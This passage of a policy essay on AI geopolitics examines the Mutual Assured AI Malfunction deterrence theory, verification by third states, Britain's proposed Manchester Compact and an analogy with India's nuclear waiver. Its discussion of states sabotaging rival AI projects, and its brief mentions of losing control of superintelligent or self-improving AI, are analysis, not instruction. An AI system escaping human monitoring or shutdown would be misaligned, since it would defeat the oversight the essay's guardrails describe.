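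Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), an influential theory from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), treats the threat of sabotage as a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

They argue that if one state tries to build superintelligence, it will either lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and have its rivals at its mercy. The rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect, and they can do so because large AI projects are easy to spy on and disrupt. Burying a data centre for protection would make construction take three to five times as long and still wouldn't keep out spies. A government that understands this will expect to lose its project and won't start it.

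The threat would rise in steps, from spying to secret interference, open cyberattack, physical attack and wider conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to make these steps clear to one another, so that nobody mistakes a limited action for the start of a war. They also propose placing large data centres far from cities. They think MAIM already describes the situation between the leading powers and needs no long treaty negotiation, though it needs maintenance.

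The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear power attacks because the other would destroy it in return. The punishment under MAIM is much milder, since the offender loses a project and not its cities. Suppose a state gains *W* if its project succeeds and loses *K* if rivals disable it, which happens with probability *d*. On average it gains by trying if

(1 − *d*) × *W* > *d* × *K*.

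If success is worth 20 times what a state would lose from a stopped project, the state should try unless rivals have more than a 95% chance of stopping it, which few intelligence services can promise.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by saying that rivals could also threaten things unrelated to AI. If that made the loss as large as the prize, a 50% chance of being stopped would be enough to deter. But the rivals would then have to threaten enormous harm to a country that may have nuclear weapons, which would make their threat less believable.

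Rivals also have to recognise when a project is dangerous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore disagree about how advanced the same laboratory is. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that inspections could separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, perhaps with AI inspectors that report only whether a site is following the rules.

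*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary pause because a treaty without verification would be ineffective, yet its own proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), also works much better with inspections. It argues that states would have a reason to let inspectors in if they feared sabotage. This makes MAIM more like the draft treaty than it first appears, since the treaty also lets its parties disrupt a forbidden project. The main difference is that the parties to the treaty would agree on the rules before anyone made threats, while MAIM relies on threats to produce the rules.

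### Why more players make it less stable

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival considers the risk unacceptable. If six states are involved instead of two, each has to satisfy five rivals rather than one, and the most nervous state in effect sets the limit for everyone.

More rivals also mean more false alarms. Suppose each capable rival has a 2% chance a year of wrongly deciding that a project is dangerous and attacking it. With one rival, the chance of at least one such attack in five years is about 10%. With five rivals, it is about 40%. The 2% is invented, but the risk would rise with the number of rivals at any other rate too.

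A state whose AI training run is sabotaged can guess who was responsible if it has only one capable rival, but if it has several it may guess wrong. It may not even know whether it was attacked, because training runs sometimes fail on their own. Rendall and colleagues warn that undetected cyberattacks and deception by third parties could make leaders misjudge a crisis. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, relied heavily on states usually being able to tell where a missile came from.

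Hendrycks and colleagues think deterrence works only among rational actors, so they would limit how many actors are involved by keeping large quantities of chips away from reckless regimes and extremists. But disrupting a data centre takes far fewer chips than building one, so Russia could be important in MAIM long before it had a frontier model. The danger for the Emirates is that its campus could become a target in a quarrel between its American tenants and China.

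So far MAIM is hard to confirm. American laboratories have kept advancing since 2025 without any publicly known sabotage by a rival state. This may be because no government yet considers their projects dangerous enough to sabotage, or because the threat of sabotage isn't credible. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China has decided to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American threats could help start the race that MAIM is meant to restrain.

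### Whether a third state can certify the rivals

Outside states might do better to offer their services as intermediaries than to make threats. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that when great powers can't credibly verify each other's AI, capable states between them can mediate, certify and translate between their rules. Even developers struggle to explain their AI systems, so trust comes to depend on audits and certificates, and whoever runs those gains influence.

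Tran supports this with three cases. South Korea delayed choosing a side and obtained American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep equipping their factories in China. Singapore published a framework for governing AI in 2019 and works with American, Chinese and European partners on separate tasks. India used its G20 presidency in 2023 to move the discussion from security towards development and inclusion.

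None of the three states verified one rival's conduct for the other. South Korea won its companies exemptions that Washington could revoke. India changed the wording of declarations, and did so again in New Delhi in 2026. Singapore comes closest to a verification role because it has experience of assurance. Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI* describes Singapore's plans for rigorous testing, common standards and third-party verification, which are meant to give companies and their customers confidence. Certification designed for that purpose would not persuade the Chinese army that an American laboratory had stopped training.

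The evidence supports the limited conclusion that these states have protected their own freedom to act and influenced the language of AI governance. Tran doesn't claim that a central position automatically brings leverage.

Neutral inspectors may be harder to find than skilled ones. All three countries signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration, so Beijing may not trust them. It might still accept Singaporean inspectors on a mixed team, especially if it could reject individual inspectors and send its own people along.

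Outside states can make a limit on AI easier to verify, but the United States and China must also want a limit and want it checked. In the mid-1980s, India, Sweden, Mexico, Argentina, Greece and Tanzania offered to help monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests. The Reagan administration wanted to keep testing and didn't take up the offer.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain has made the most recent offer of help. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, to be agreed during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails". The right-hand column lists possible checks for each.

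| Guardrail | What somebody could check |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Whether monitoring and shutdown work in tests of existing models |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Whether reports arrive on time and match the company's records |
| Independent experts can check that developers manage the risks | Whether the experts get the access they ask for |
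| AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Security against theft and misuse, though much of this is an aim and not a rule |

The compact would thus verify how developers behave, not how many chips a country has or how long it trains a model. The announcement contains no training limit, no inspections of states and no penalties. Such verification could still complement a training limit, because counting chips reveals little about better training methods, while experts inside a laboratory might notice that its AI had begun to improve itself with little human help, the danger Burnham stressed.

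The first guardrail is the hardest to verify. Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). An inspector could confirm that a company had followed the best available method without knowing whether the next model would follow instructions.

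Britain has useful expertise, and Burnham offered the institute's help to other countries. Britain is also due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. But it has little power to compel anyone. Anthropic released a model in September without giving the institute early access. The government is putting international agreement ahead of its own dedicated AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026), so for now its checks depend largely on the companies' consent. Burnham spoke or planned to speak to the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but the announcement mentions no Chinese developer.

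The G20 brings together the United States, China, Russia, India, Saudi Arabia and the EU, which neither Pax Silica nor China's organisation can do. But it works by consensus, President Trump opposes strong regulation, and Russia could repeat the tactics it used in Geneva. A declaration of principles is therefore much more likely than inspections. Britain could achieve more by starting with a smaller group that accepts real checks and letting others join later.

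### What brought India halfway into the nuclear system

India's history with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a holdout can join an arms-control system. The 1968 treaty recognises only states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers, and requires all other members to forgo such weapons. India called this discriminatory and refused to sign. After it tested a nuclear device in 1974, supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control exports. India tested again in 1998.

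By the mid-2000s, India's reactors were short of uranium, and Washington wanted India as a partner against China. In 2005 the two governments agreed on a deal, and in September 2008 the suppliers' group gave India a waiver that let it buy nuclear fuel and reactors for civilian use. In return, India placed 14 of its 22 reactors under international inspection, tightened its export controls and repeated its promise not to test, though it kept its nuclear weapons.

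Three decades of restrictions had not made India sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they had left it short of nuclear fuel, which made the US offer of civilian nuclear trade attractive. India also gained recognition as a responsible nuclear state and had the United States as a powerful sponsor. In Stedman's terms, India was a limited spoiler, and inducement worked. An AI agreement might win India over in a similar way, by guaranteeing it access to chips and the best models and giving it a vote on future limits.

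The waiver satisfied one holdout, India, but gave another, Pakistan, a reason to obstruct. Pakistan wanted the same treatment and didn't get it. Since 2009, in another Geneva forum that works by consensus, it has blocked talks on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons. It argues that India can now use imported uranium for electricity and save its own for bombs.

Copying the deal for AI would be harder, because the two technologies differ in ways that affect what a holdout can do.

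| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main ingredient | Weapons-grade material has few civilian uses | The same chips run hospital software and train banned models |
| Amount needed | Several kilograms per bomb, and this changes slowly | The operations needed for a given result fall about sixfold a year |
| Making another | Every bomb needs more material | A copy of a model costs almost nothing |
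| Discovery | A test explosion shakes the ground | A training run can look like other heavy computing |

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium. The comparison works well for production, since few companies can make the best chips, but much less well once the chips have reached a customer.

Nuclear suppliers could tolerate eight uninspected Indian reactors because those reactors added to an arsenal India already had. But one uninspected military data centre with 35,000 Blackwell chips could break a training limit in weeks. India would therefore have to let inspectors into sites it was allowed to keep closed in 2008, and would presumably ask for much more in return.

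An AI agreement would also have far less time. India waited 34 years after its first nuclear test for a waiver from nuclear export rules, whereas a fixed training limit might stop holding back today's frontier models in less than three years. Washington and Beijing would therefore have to make India an offer at the start, before a shortage gave it a reason to accept.
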